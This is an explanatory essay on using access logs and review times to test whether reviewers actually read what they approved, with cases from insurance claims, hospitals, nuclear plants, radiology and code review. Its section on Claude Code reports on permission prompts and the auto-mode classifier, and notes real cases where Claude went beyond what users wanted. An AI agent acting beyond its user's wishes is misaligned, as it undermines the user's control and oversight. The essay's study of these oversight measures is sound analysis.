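A click trace lists the records a reviewer opened, so it can show that she didn't open a required record before signing, which review times can't show. If the log captures every opening and has no entry for that record before she signed, she did not review it in that system, even if she spent an hour on the case. On claim 5521, the reviewer opened only the summary, so she can't have read the medical report in the claims software. This conclusion doesn't depend on an inactivity cutoff or an estimate of her reading speed.

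A log entry for the medical report would show that she opened it, but she might have closed it without reading it. Click traces are therefore better for detecting missed reviews than for confirming that a review took place.

### Replaying the log against the procedure

An auditor can compare one log with one rule by eye, but she needs software to check ten thousand cases. She can use a method called conformance checking, in which an analyst writes the procedure as a model, replays the log of each case through it, and counts the deviations. The method comes from process mining, a field that reconstructs how organisations work from their logs. The Dutch computer scientist Wil van der Aalst did much to establish the field.

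*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes a common method called token replay. The software places a token at the start of the model, and each step consumes a token and produces one for the next step. If the log contains a step whose token isn't there, the software adds a missing token so the replay can continue. Tokens left unused at the end are called remaining tokens.

Suppose the rule has four steps: open the request, open the record, open the policy, and sign. A reviewer's log contains every step except opening the policy. The table shows the running totals during the replay.

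| Stage | Consumed so far | Produced so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | The software places the first token |
| Open request | 1 | 2 | Normal step |
| Open record | 2 | 3 | Normal step |
| Sign | 3 | 4 | The token from "open policy" is missing, so the software adds one |
| End | 4 | 4 | The software removes the final token, and the one waiting for "open policy" remains |

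These totals follow the counting rules in *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019), under which the token at the start counts as produced and a missing token also counts as consumed. The usual summary of the result is a score called fitness:

fitness = ½ × (1 − missing ÷ consumed) + ½ × (1 − remaining ÷ produced)

If a replay consumes 4 tokens and produces 4, with 1 missing and 1 remaining, both halves of the formula use 1 − ¼, so fitness is 0.75. A case that replays without any missing tokens has a fitness of 1, according to *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026).

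### What the fitness score hides

The score is the same whichever of the four steps the reviewer skips. She would also get 0.75 if she had opened the policy but not the patient's record, or if she had skipped only the request form, which might just repeat the record. Anyone who sees only the score can't tell a trivial omission from one that defeats the purpose of the review.

Other logs produce stranger results under the same four-step rule.

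| Logged actions, in order | Consumed and produced (each) | Missing and remaining (each) | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, record, policy, sign | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Request, policy, record, sign | 5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Request, record, sign, policy | 5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Request, record, sign | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Request, sign | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Sign | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Record, sign | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |

A reviewer who signs without opening anything scores 0.50, while one who opens the record and then signs scores 0.33. The second score is lower because token replay counts breaks in the sequence rather than skipped steps. Going straight to the signature creates one long break, while opening only the record creates two breaks, one before that step and one after it.

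Reading the policy before the record is harmless under most rules, but it receives the same penalty as signing off before opening the policy. An analyst can avoid this by writing a model that allows either order wherever the rule does.

Skipping a step lowers fitness less in a longer procedure. If a procedure has *n* steps in a row and the reviewer skips one, fitness is 1 − 1/*n*. A twenty-step procedure then scores 0.95, even if the skipped step was the only one that mattered.

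Combining many cases into one score can hide even more. To score a whole log, the software adds up the tokens from every case before it applies the formula. *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (2020) points out that the result differs from the average of the individual scores. Suppose 90 cases follow all four steps and 10 contain only a signature. The average score is 0.95, but the whole log scores 0.98 because the complete cases contribute more tokens. A manager would probably be pleased with 0.98, even though the system recorded no review for one approval in ten.

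*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* also uses each missing token to identify the step that the log lacks, which is more informative than the score but can still be incomplete. In the case with only a signature, the single missing token identifies only the policy, although the reviewer also skipped the request and the record. If one record is vital, the auditor can count the cases in which the reviewer did not open it before signing. Software that replays whole procedures is more useful when they have many steps and several permitted routes.

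### Alerts and notes that clinicians did not open

The share of records that reviewers seem to skip also depends on how long a period the researcher checks. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, primary care doctors went straight from an alert to the patient's record in 33.8% of 616 cases. The researchers thought doctors might open an alert between appointments and deal with it later, so they extended the search to the end of the following day. By then, doctors had done something in the record after 538 of all 799 alerts, or 67.3%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the larger group includes 172 alerts that somebody else opened first. Even so, an auditor who stopped looking after five minutes would have reported about twice the share of neglected alerts.

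The result also depends on which parts of the record are counted. The 67.3% includes doctors who opened any section, even the patient's demographic details. Most of the alerts concerned new or high-risk drugs and gave no specific instruction. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* reports that the two doctors who designed these alerts, and vetted them every week for four months before the trial, were certain recipients would check the full medication list. Recipients opened that list or ordered a medicine after only 16.0% of these alerts. The response was left to their judgement, so they broke no rule, and some may have checked the drugs by phone or known them already.

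*Use of electronic clinical documentation* (Hripcsak, Vawdrey and colleagues, 2011) examined the audit logs of everyone who wrote or viewed notes at an urban academic medical centre. Nobody read 16% of the notes. For nurses' notes, 38% had no reader other than the author, compared with 16% for senior doctors' notes and 8% for those of doctors in training. A hospital therefore can't assume a doctor has seen a nurse's concern just because the nurse wrote it down. These figures don't measure broken rules, though, since no procedure requires someone to read every note.

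People can also open a record for reasons other than review. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* counted views of doctors' daily notes in the 12 hours after signing. It left out views by doctors on the patient's own team because it assumed they had opened the notes as part of writing them. An insurance auditor has to make a similar choice about which openings to count if the examiner who prepares a claim also approves it, because the examiner may have opened the medical report only to copy a date into the form.

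We can learn little from the number of records opened without a rule about which ones matter. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* (Chen, Hribar and colleagues, 2021) analysed 9,775 follow-up visits to an academic eye clinic. The eye doctors opened a median of one note per visit, and on average 2.6% of those available. Their staff opened a median of two, and on average 4.1%. But a patient who has attended for years may have dozens of notes, and the latest may summarise the rest. A doctor who opens only the latest note could be better prepared than a colleague who opens five old ones.

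### Fund companies and shareholder votes

Fund companies vote on behalf of their investors at the annual meetings of companies whose shares they hold. Before each meeting, the company publishes a proxy statement, which describes the directors, pay plans and proposals up for a vote. Anyone can read it on EDGAR, a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) website that logs every request. Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry (2021) used these logs in *Investors’ Attention to Corporate Governance* to study which fund companies opened proxy statements before voting.

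The SEC hides the last part of each computer's internet address, but large fund companies often own whole blocks of addresses, so Iliev and colleagues could still match requests to 89 of these companies. Their 2019 working paper covers 219,840 combinations of fund company, portfolio company and year between 2011 and 2017. The fund company opened the current proxy statement in only about 11% of them. The five largest fund companies opened proxy statements for 29% of the companies they owned.

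Some of the other 89% were informed votes. Fund companies can also get the documents from a data service such as Bloomberg, or one employee can download them for everyone. The researchers left out any fund company that looked up less than 1% of its portfolio on EDGAR each quarter, since it presumably relied on another source. But a fund company that uses EDGAR for some of its holdings and Bloomberg for the rest would still seem to neglect many of its holdings. Mass downloads explain less, because the share of combinations with any governance research rose only from 13.8% to 14.4% when the researchers counted computers that fetched at least 1,000 filings in a day.

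Comparisons within the data are more reliable than the totals. Fund companies did 7.4% less research for meetings in spring, when more than half of all meetings take place. They are unlikely to switch to another data source every spring, so the drop probably reflects a shortage of time. Fund companies that did more research on a meeting with one controversial item were more likely to vote against the advice of ISS, the largest company that advises investors on such votes. This suggests that fund companies that don't open the documents tend to follow the recommendation, although a company that already doubted the advice would also have had more reason to open them.

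### Door records at nuclear plants

A log is a stronger check on a signature if the person who signs has no part in writing the log. At nuclear plants, operators walk set rounds and record the condition of each area they inspect. On March 1, 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared one operator's entries with records from the card readers on the plant's doors. The operator had written "SAT", for satisfactory, for some areas that, according to the door records, he had not entered.

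The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned other plants about the problem in *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992). According to the notice, random checks found no discrepancies at the Haddam Neck plant, but at Millstone several operators had logged rounds they had not completed. Oyster Creek was already comparing door records with logged rounds and also found false entries. Across Seabrook, Millstone and Oyster Creek, at least one person was dismissed, several resigned and others were suspended.

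Door records suit this purpose because nobody can inspect a closed room without going in. But they can miss an operator who follows a colleague through an open door without using his own card, and they show only that someone entered, not that he looked at the equipment.

Inspectors then reviewed the issue nationwide. The NRC's *Verification of Plant Records (Generic Letter 93-03)* (1993) reports at least one mismatch between door records and signed logs at about 30 sites. That count shows the problem was widespread, but it doesn't show what share of rounds operators skipped, because plants checked samples of different sizes and some had more card readers than others.

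The reasons also varied. Some operators believed that their signature meant only that someone had done the round, not necessarily the person signing. At one plant, operators could not reasonably finish the rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to put on and take off protective clothing so often. Nobody could tell from the door records whether an operator had lied, misunderstood the signature or had too little time. The NRC listed remedies for all of these, including clarifying what a signature means and checking that the rounds fit into the shift.

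### A radiologist's signatures and an incomplete log

Rajashakher Reddy, a radiologist in Atlanta, ran a company that interpreted X-rays and scans for hospitals without enough radiologists. Technicians drafted reports, and a radiologist was supposed to examine the images before signing. In 2011 a jury convicted Reddy of fraud and falsifying records, and a judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

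The Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011) gives the prosecution's account. Over eight months, Reddy signed more than 70,000 reports but viewed images fewer than 5,900 times. Dozens of reports were signed in his name while he was on aeroplanes without internet access, and prosecutors said employees had used his password. They also accused him of telling staff to destroy the real access logs and give investigators false ones.

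In 2013, a federal appeals court vacated all the convictions and sent the case back for a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly excluded a defence expert, not because the logs were unreliable. The court still called the prosecution's circumstantial evidence strong. But Judge Voorhees's opinion in *United States of America versus Rajashakher P. Reddy* (2013) also describes serious gaps in the logs.

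The image system recorded views only when they went through the company's main server in Atlanta. Reddy said he had spent much of his time at one client, Upson hospital, where he opened images through a different server. Another radiologist who had worked there had 64 logged views for about 7,077 reports, or less than 1%, compared with about 8% for Reddy, who had 5,840 views for 71,512 reports. Either both doctors had signed nearly all their reports there without opening the images, or the log had missed most of their work. The company's head of IT, who testified for the prosecution, called the logs "junk".

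Testimony about a single day raised the same doubt. On July 4, 2007, the log showed 26 views by Reddy and 253 signed reports. A technician who worked with him that day called the figure of 26 "ridiculous", because Reddy had given him detailed feedback on hundreds of reports.

The flight records are better evidence of who signed the reports than of who looked at the images. Reddy could have examined an image before boarding and left an employee to sign the report. The fast signing also has a possible explanation, since the company's typist testified that she returned dictated reports to him in large batches, which he then signed one after another.

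The excluded expert had compared 1,060 reports with their images and agreed with 1,053 of them. Voorhees reasoned that a jury could take such accuracy as a sign that a radiologist had done the work. This is relevant but not conclusive, because technicians might also have been right most of the time if most images were routine. A more informative test would have been to find drafts with mistakes and see whether Reddy had corrected them.

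The number of reports is evidence independent of the access log. Signing 71,512 in eight months means about 300 a day without a day off, or two minutes each in a ten-hour day. The prosecution's expert thought this physically impossible. On appeal, Reddy argued that a measure that accounted for the complexity of the work would put his output only slightly above that of his next most productive colleague. The prosecution itself contended that he typically handled simpler images, which should take less time to read.

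### What a missing click cannot exclude

Even when a log records every opening, a reviewer may have seen the information without opening the record herself, perhaps in a printed copy or on a colleague's screen. Hospital teams observed for *Assessing EHR use during hospital morning rounds* shared information from patients' records both aloud and on screen, sometimes before entering the patient's room. In such a team, the log might show one doctor opening a test result that four people then discussed.

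The same information may also appear on a screen that the log doesn't cover, such as the tracking board in an emergency department, so a doctor who never opened the results page may still have seen every result. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* cites earlier research which found that doctors spent the second-largest share of their time in the record system on the tracking board over a shift.

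A reviewer may have opened the record before the request reached her, perhaps for an earlier claim by the same patient. The auditor should therefore include log entries from before the submission and search by patient as well as claim number. A backdated sign-off or a wrong clock can also change the apparent order of events.

Reviewers sometimes open a record by accident. *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views* notes that its logs could not distinguish intentional from accidental switches between screens, though its researchers considered this a minor problem. The problem matters more in an audit that depends on a single click. If the medical report was open for half a second between two other pages, the reviewer has technically met a rule that requires her to open it, so the auditor also needs to know how long it stayed open.

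The best way to find out what a missing entry means is to test the log. The researchers who studied primary care alerts had no guide to the codes in their log, so they created simulated patients. A doctor opened the alerts and various parts of these patients' charts while a data manager looked for the entries each action left. An auditor can do the same with a dummy claim, opening the medical report by every route that reviewers use, including the search results, a preview pane and a computer at another office. At Reddy's company, opening one image from Upson hospital might have revealed the gap in the log before anyone relied on the log in court. If the preview pane shows the whole report and leaves no entry, a missing entry doesn't prove that a reviewer with access to the pane did not read the report.

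## Code review and the approval of AI agents' actions

Most software companies require a second programmer to approve a change before it becomes part of the product. The author submits the changed lines as a pull request. A reviewer reads them, comments, and may ask for corrections before approving. Someone then merges the change into the shared code. Platforms such as GitHub record the time of the submission, each comment, the approval and the merge. They also record how many lines changed, so an auditor knows how much the reviewer had to read.

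Public records of code reviews usually don't show when a reviewer opened the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) notes that the people who run a project may inspect a pull request without leaving a comment. Without the opening time, measures of review can be very misleading. Suppose an author submits a 60-line change at 10:00, and the reviewer opens it at 13:00 and approves it with one comment at 13:03. The reviewer spent three seconds per changed line. An auditor who knows only the time from submission to approval would divide 183 minutes by 60 lines and get about three minutes per line, which would suggest a careful review.

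### Meta's "Eyeball Time"

A company that runs its own review software can measure how long reviewers look at a change. Meta (2022) describes its code review team using such a measure while trying to speed up reviews. The team's main measure was "Time In Review", the total time a change spends waiting for reviewers, excluding the time its author spends on corrections. In early 2021 the median was a few hours, but the slowest quarter of reviews could take as long as a day. Engineers were less satisfied the longer their slowest quarter of reviews took, so the team set out to shorten those reviews.

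Reviewers can easily shorten Time In Review by approving changes unread. The team therefore also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, and expected it to fall if rubber-stamping increased. Meta introduced three features and reported these results:

| Feature | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Suggests another change as soon as a reviewer finishes one | 17% more review actions per day |
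| Recommends reviewers who know the code and are at work | 1.5% more changes reviewed within 24 hours |
| Sends chat reminders about changes that have waited too long | Average Time In Review down 7%, share of changes waiting over three days down 12% |

The result for the first feature most needs a check against rubber-stamping, because accepting a change counts as a review action and a reviewer who approved everything unread would score very well. But Meta's post gives no figures for Eyeball Time, so readers can't tell whether reviewers looked at each change for as long as before. DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges* confirms that the team also used Eyeball Time as a safeguard when it tested the reminders, starting with 15 volunteer teams.

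Eyeball Time can miss rubber-stamping because it adds up all reviewers' time. If two reviewers each look at a change for six minutes, the total is 12 minutes. The total is the same if one looks for 11 minutes and the other approves after one minute, although the second review may be a formality.

### Approvals that are too fast for their size

Programmers call a sign of possible trouble in code a "smell". Doğan and Tüzün (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells*, applied the idea to reviews. They collected complaints about bad practice from 39 academic and industry sources, then surveyed 32 experienced developers. One of the seven smells they defined is the "LGTM" ("looks good to me") review, in which the reviewer examines the change carelessly and approves it straight away. All 32 developers agreed with the definition.

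No log records laxness, so an auditor needs a threshold. Doğan and Tüzün asked the developers where to set their thresholds, and for "sleeping reviews", which take too long, the answers led them to raise the limit from 24 to 48 hours. For LGTM reviews, as for insurance files, the limit has to depend on the size of the item:

review rate = lines changed ÷ hours spent reviewing

A common limit on review speed is about 200 lines of code per hour. It comes from software inspections, the formal meetings Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, at which programmers went through code together. At that rate, the 60-line change needs 18 minutes. The reviewer who took three minutes was working at 1,200 lines per hour, six times the limit.

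*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) studied how review rate affects defect removal, using two sets of 371 and 246 programs. The analysis adjusted for other factors, which matters because slow reviewers may also be better programmers. The programs came from a training method in which developers review their own work, so a review-rate limit based on them may not suit someone reading a colleague's code for the first time.

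Industry advice also limits how much code to review at once. A vendor's case study on CMCrossroads reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a review covered more than 200 lines, and recommends a maximum of 200 to 400 lines. This may be because reviewers tire, or because large changes often contain repetitive code with fewer defects.

A rate of 200 lines per hour is a standard for thorough work, but a real review can plausibly be faster. A variable renamed in 300 places takes little time to check, while a single line of encryption code may take an hour. A review rate of 1,200 lines per hour is therefore a reason to look at the change, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped it.

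Doğan and Tüzün found at least one smell in 72.2% of 226,292 reviews from eight open-source projects. The seven smells include slow reviews, missing descriptions and changes that are too large, so this figure does not measure how often reviewers rubber-stamp changes. Only one of the eight projects warned against LGTM reviews in its contributor guidelines, so reviewers in the other seven who approved too quickly may not have broken any written rule.

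Some evidence links hasty or missing reviews to worse code. Doğan and Tüzün cite a study by McIntosh and other researchers in which hastily reviewed changes tended to have more defects. They also cite Bavota and Russo, who found that unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. Neither finding proves that the lack of review caused the defects, because a team working to a deadline may write worse code and also review it less.

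### A company that doubled its output

It is harder for reviewers to keep to a limit on lines per hour when AI tools write most of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

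The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold because more developers were also submitting changes. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. At 200 lines per hour, a reviewer would have needed roughly three and a half times as many hours.

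The company relied more on automated reviews instead of making those hours available, and people commented on a smaller share of the pull requests.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

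A reviewer who approves a change silently may have read it carefully and had nothing to add. But the median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout the study, while the number of silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. That would make sense if reviewers had time for only a few careful reviews and approved the extra changes quickly. The study has no data on how long they looked at each change, so it can't confirm this.

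He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, those written by AI took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and received about 9% more human comments. He and colleagues think the delay mainly reflects a bottleneck, because the company produced changes faster than people could review them. An auditor who looked only at approval times might instead conclude that reviewers were taking more care with AI-written code.

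The company's overall times later improved because fewer changes went through the slower reviews in which a person commented, not because people reviewed faster. The time within which 90% of merged changes were finished, counted from the first piece of work, rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and fell in early 2026. For changes that received a human comment, it rose from 63 hours to a peak of about 114 and was still about 73 in 2026.

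Automated accounts can also distort the measures. They made about 38% of the review entries and about half of the comments, and a bot may respond within seconds of a submission. If He and colleagues had counted bots as reviewers, the company would have appeared to review most of its code almost immediately. An auditor should remove automated accounts before measuring human review.

### What flat revert rates can show

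If reviewers miss a serious fault, developers may later undo the change with a new pull request, called a revert. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests at the company. They should have risen sharply if less human review had let through many changes that immediately broke the product. The share of pull requests that developers merged also changed little, falling from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out other harms.

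The number of failures can grow even when the percentage stays the same. Suppose 2% of 1,000 pull requests are reverts, or 20 in total. If the volume grows 3.1 times and the rate stays at 2%, there are 62 reverts, and customers could face about three times as many faults.

Developers can also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it. He and colleagues estimate that using AI increased developers' bug-fix pull requests 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Some of the extra fixes may have repaired new AI-written code, and others may have dealt with old bugs that nobody had had time to fix. The company's pull request data can't distinguish between the two.

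One check suggests that AI-written changes did not need unusually many repairs. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, and the difference between the two effects was too small to distinguish from chance. They seem to have been busier in general. The check doesn't show whether a fix concerned the earlier change, and it doesn't count repairs by other people.

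Some faults also take much longer than a week to appear. A security hole may go unnoticed until someone exploits it, and code that nobody understands may cause trouble only when a developer has to change it. Developers can't revert a faulty change until someone notices the fault, which may take longer when fewer people read the code.

A more favourable possible explanation is that automated tests caught most of the faults that would have led to reverts, so human review prevented few of them even before 2025. In that case, the company lost little protection against such faults. Review also teaches a second person how the code works, and the company may still have lost that benefit.

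### How quickly projects approve agents' changes

Public projects provide evidence from many more teams. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in every month it covered, pull requests written by AI agents had a shorter median time to merge than those written by people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five agents and found that projects merged pull requests from all five faster on average than those from people. They merged changes by OpenAI's Codex fastest, perhaps because developers gave it simpler tasks.

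Pull requests from four of the five agents also received more comments than those from people. This seems inconsistent with hasty approval, but software may have written many of the comments. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found that agents wrote about 72% of the review comments. Only about 39% of the pull requests had any recorded review. Of those, agents alone reviewed 59% and people alone reviewed 10%.

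Many changes that people write with AI also have no recorded review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written with AI had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. AI-assisted pull requests from people who had written little of the project's code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for changes written without AI, where less established contributors waited longer. There is no obvious reason why unfamiliar contributors should need less checking when they use AI.

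Some projects seem to choose which agent-written changes need human review based on risk. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, projects that sometimes merge without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For human authors, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. A fault in a test usually does less immediate harm than one in the product, so reviewing fewer test changes may be a sensible use of limited time, as long as the project's rules allow it.

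When people do review AI-written code, they may discuss it more than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds at their company. An analysis of conversations leaves out changes that nobody discussed, so many changes could still have been merged without review.

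Reviewers may also be paying less attention to code written by people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per 1,000 changed lines fell for every type of pull request in open-source projects for AI research and development. The rate for human-written changes dropped towards the rate for AI-written ones. Longer changes could account for part of the fall, because three comments on a change give a lower rate if it takes 200 lines instead of 100.

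In the same study, AI-written pull requests were less likely to have a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. This suggests that it came mostly from a few people who submitted many changes, rather than from a general habit of accepting AI-written code without human review.

### Approving an agent's next action

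People who use AI agents may also have to approve individual actions before there is a finished change to review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), the default settings of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, required users to approve every file change and every command it ran on their computers. With these settings, the user sees each proposed action in a permission prompt and accepts or rejects it. A long task can produce hundreds of these prompts.

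Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes such high rates as a sign that many users click without reading, but most commands are probably harmless, so careful users would accept nearly all of them too. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but a user may reject a plan simply because she wants the work done differently.

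Anthropic hired a research company to test whether 1,053 paid professionals would notice dangerous commands. Each tester used Claude Code in a test environment, and at some point in the session the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, much as doctors became quicker to dismiss a repeated alert. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, so repetition might not explain the whole decline.

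The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, because a mistake could not damage their own files. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the test was about dangerous commands. The rate for people working on their own projects could therefore be higher than 13.6%. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make an alternative to manual approval the default.

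That alternative, auto mode, uses another AI model to check risky actions and block those that seem dangerous. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. The experiment supports replacing the approvals that typical users give, but careful reviewers might do much better than the testers did.

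Many users had already stopped approving each action. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point turned off permission prompts or told the program not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of 9% compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may watch the work and step in when something looks wrong instead of approving actions in advance, and an auditor who counted only approvals would miss this supervision.

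Neither of Anthropic's posts comparing auto mode with manual approval gives the dwell time of each prompt, meaning how long people took over it, and no other developer appears to have published such figures. Anthropic has measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, but this doesn't show how long users spend reading prompts.

Even with those times, it would be hard to set a minimum review time. A command to delete a folder may take only about a second to read, but to judge whether it is safe, the user has to know what is in the folder and whether a copy exists. A user who has just created the folder can answer correctly in a second, while one who has not been following the agent's work may need to look through the files first.

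## Whether a fast approval is a poor review

A review shorter than the minimum plausible time cannot have been a full one unless the reviewer had seen the material earlier. If it took longer, she may have read closely, skimmed or answered her email, so the time is weak evidence of the quality of her work. Lawyers, reporters and managers often treat a short review as proof of carelessness, even where a minimum time is hard to set.

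An impossibly short review also does not prove that the decision was wrong, because a reviewer who approves a sound claim without reading it has broken the rule but not caused an error.

### A lawsuit over half a second per image

A minimum time is useful only if it suits the task. ACR Bulletin (2020), a magazine of the American College of Radiology, describes a Florida case in which a radiologist reported bleeding under a man's scalp after a head injury but allegedly missed bleeding inside his skull. The man later died. The plaintiff's lawyer subpoenaed a record of the radiologist's keystrokes, which showed 6 minutes and 27 seconds spent on 691 images. The lawyer argued that half a second per image was lax and used this to negotiate a larger settlement. The case settled for $2 million without reaching a jury.

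Time per image is a poor measure here because radiologists don't study the images one by one. They scroll through the slices and look for anything that stands out. Some images also show the same area from another angle or in thinner slices. If the scanner had divided the same head into slices one-fifth as thick, the time per image would have been about a tenth of a second, with no more anatomy to examine.

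The ACR Bulletin adds that the lawyer would probably not have mentioned the radiologist's speed if the radiologist had made no error. To show that speed caused the error, the lawyer would have needed at least the reading times for similar scans that the same radiologist read correctly.

### When radiologists read faster

Radiology offers some of the best evidence on speed and accuracy, because software often records how long each reading takes and later tests can reveal what the reader missed. The most direct test is to make the same people work faster, as Sokolovskaya and other researchers did in a 2015 pilot experiment that the ACR Bulletin cites. Five radiologists each read 12 scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 similar scans at twice that speed. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans (10%) to 16 in 60 (27%), and four of the five did worse.

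Five people are too few to show how large the effect usually is. They had also been told to hurry, which may do more harm than a fast pace that a radiologist has developed over years. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that Muroff and Berlin, who reviewed the research, warned against generalising from such small studies. The experiment is a good reason to look into a reviewer who suddenly becomes twice as fast, but it gives little reason to suspect one who has always been faster than her colleagues.

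*Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) compared seven radiologists at two British hospitals, who read 5,191 bowel scans at their natural speeds. Those who spent longer on scans they called normal found more polyps, but the effect was small. Each 16% increase in time was associated with a 1% increase in the detection rate. Timing only these scans made the comparison fairer, because a radiologist who finds a polyp has to measure and describe it. Comparing approvals only with other approvals is fairer for the same reason, since judges and doctors take longer when they have to explain a refusal.

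Obaro and colleagues estimated each reading time from the gap between two completed reports. They excluded gaps of less than five minutes because the radiologist had probably read the scan earlier and was only signing the report. An auditor looking for rubber-stamping would have flagged these reports.

Detection also got worse over the day. Radiologists found confirmed polyps or cancers in 12.3% of the first scans they read in a day but in 7.6% of the fifth and later ones. At one hospital, they spent less time on each normal scan as the day went on. At the other hospital, review times stayed constant, so a log of them would not have shown the decline in detection.

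Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway's breast screening programme. The median time fell from 35 seconds for the tenth mammogram in a session to 23 seconds for the 150th. Over the same stretch, the share of cancers that readers marked as suspicious fell from 88.6% to 85.9%, after adjustment for the time of day, the weekday and differences between radiologists. That decline is small for a one-third cut in time, and they estimated that faster reading accounted for only 17% of it. The study counted a cancer as missed only if the other reader caught it, so the true detection rates were lower.

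Radiologists who miss a cancer have not necessarily rushed. In a screening trial in Oslo, four radiologists independently examined images of each of 24,301 women while software recorded how long they took. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* (Skaane, Østerås and colleagues, 2023) reports that radiologists spent a median of 48 seconds on ordinary mammograms with cancers they missed, compared with 32 seconds on normal ones. For three-dimensional images, the medians were almost equal, at 78 and 76 seconds. Some radiologists may have noticed the tumour and wrongly decided that it was harmless.

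In Oslo, the readers who missed tumours with a star-like outline were not unusually fast. In each of 28 cases, one of the two readers missed a tumour of this kind that showed up only in the three-dimensional readings. In 13 of these cases (46%), the reader who missed it took less than the median time for a normal examination, but about half of all normal examinations also take less than that. These readers probably saw nothing that made them stop.

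Errors can be more common in longer readings. At an American academic hospital, researchers compared 564 brain and spine scans read with errors to 1,019 read without, matching them by radiologist and type of scan. The scans with errors had taken 16.3 minutes to read on average, and the others 14.8, probably because difficult scans take longer and are easier to get wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London hospital in which speed seemed to matter less than other human and technical factors.

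Total workload may be a better warning sign than time spent on one case. In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (2024), Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues examined scans at a large American hospital. According to Radiology Business, error rates were 226% higher on shifts with 67 to 90 scans than on the lightest shifts. Busy radiologists have less time per scan, but they may also be more tired and face more interruptions.

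### Faster reading with AI assistance

AI tools can shorten a review without making it worse, because they can direct attention to the cases that need it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in Germany. Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use software that tagged some images as normal. They read the tagged images in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for images without a tag or warning. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests.

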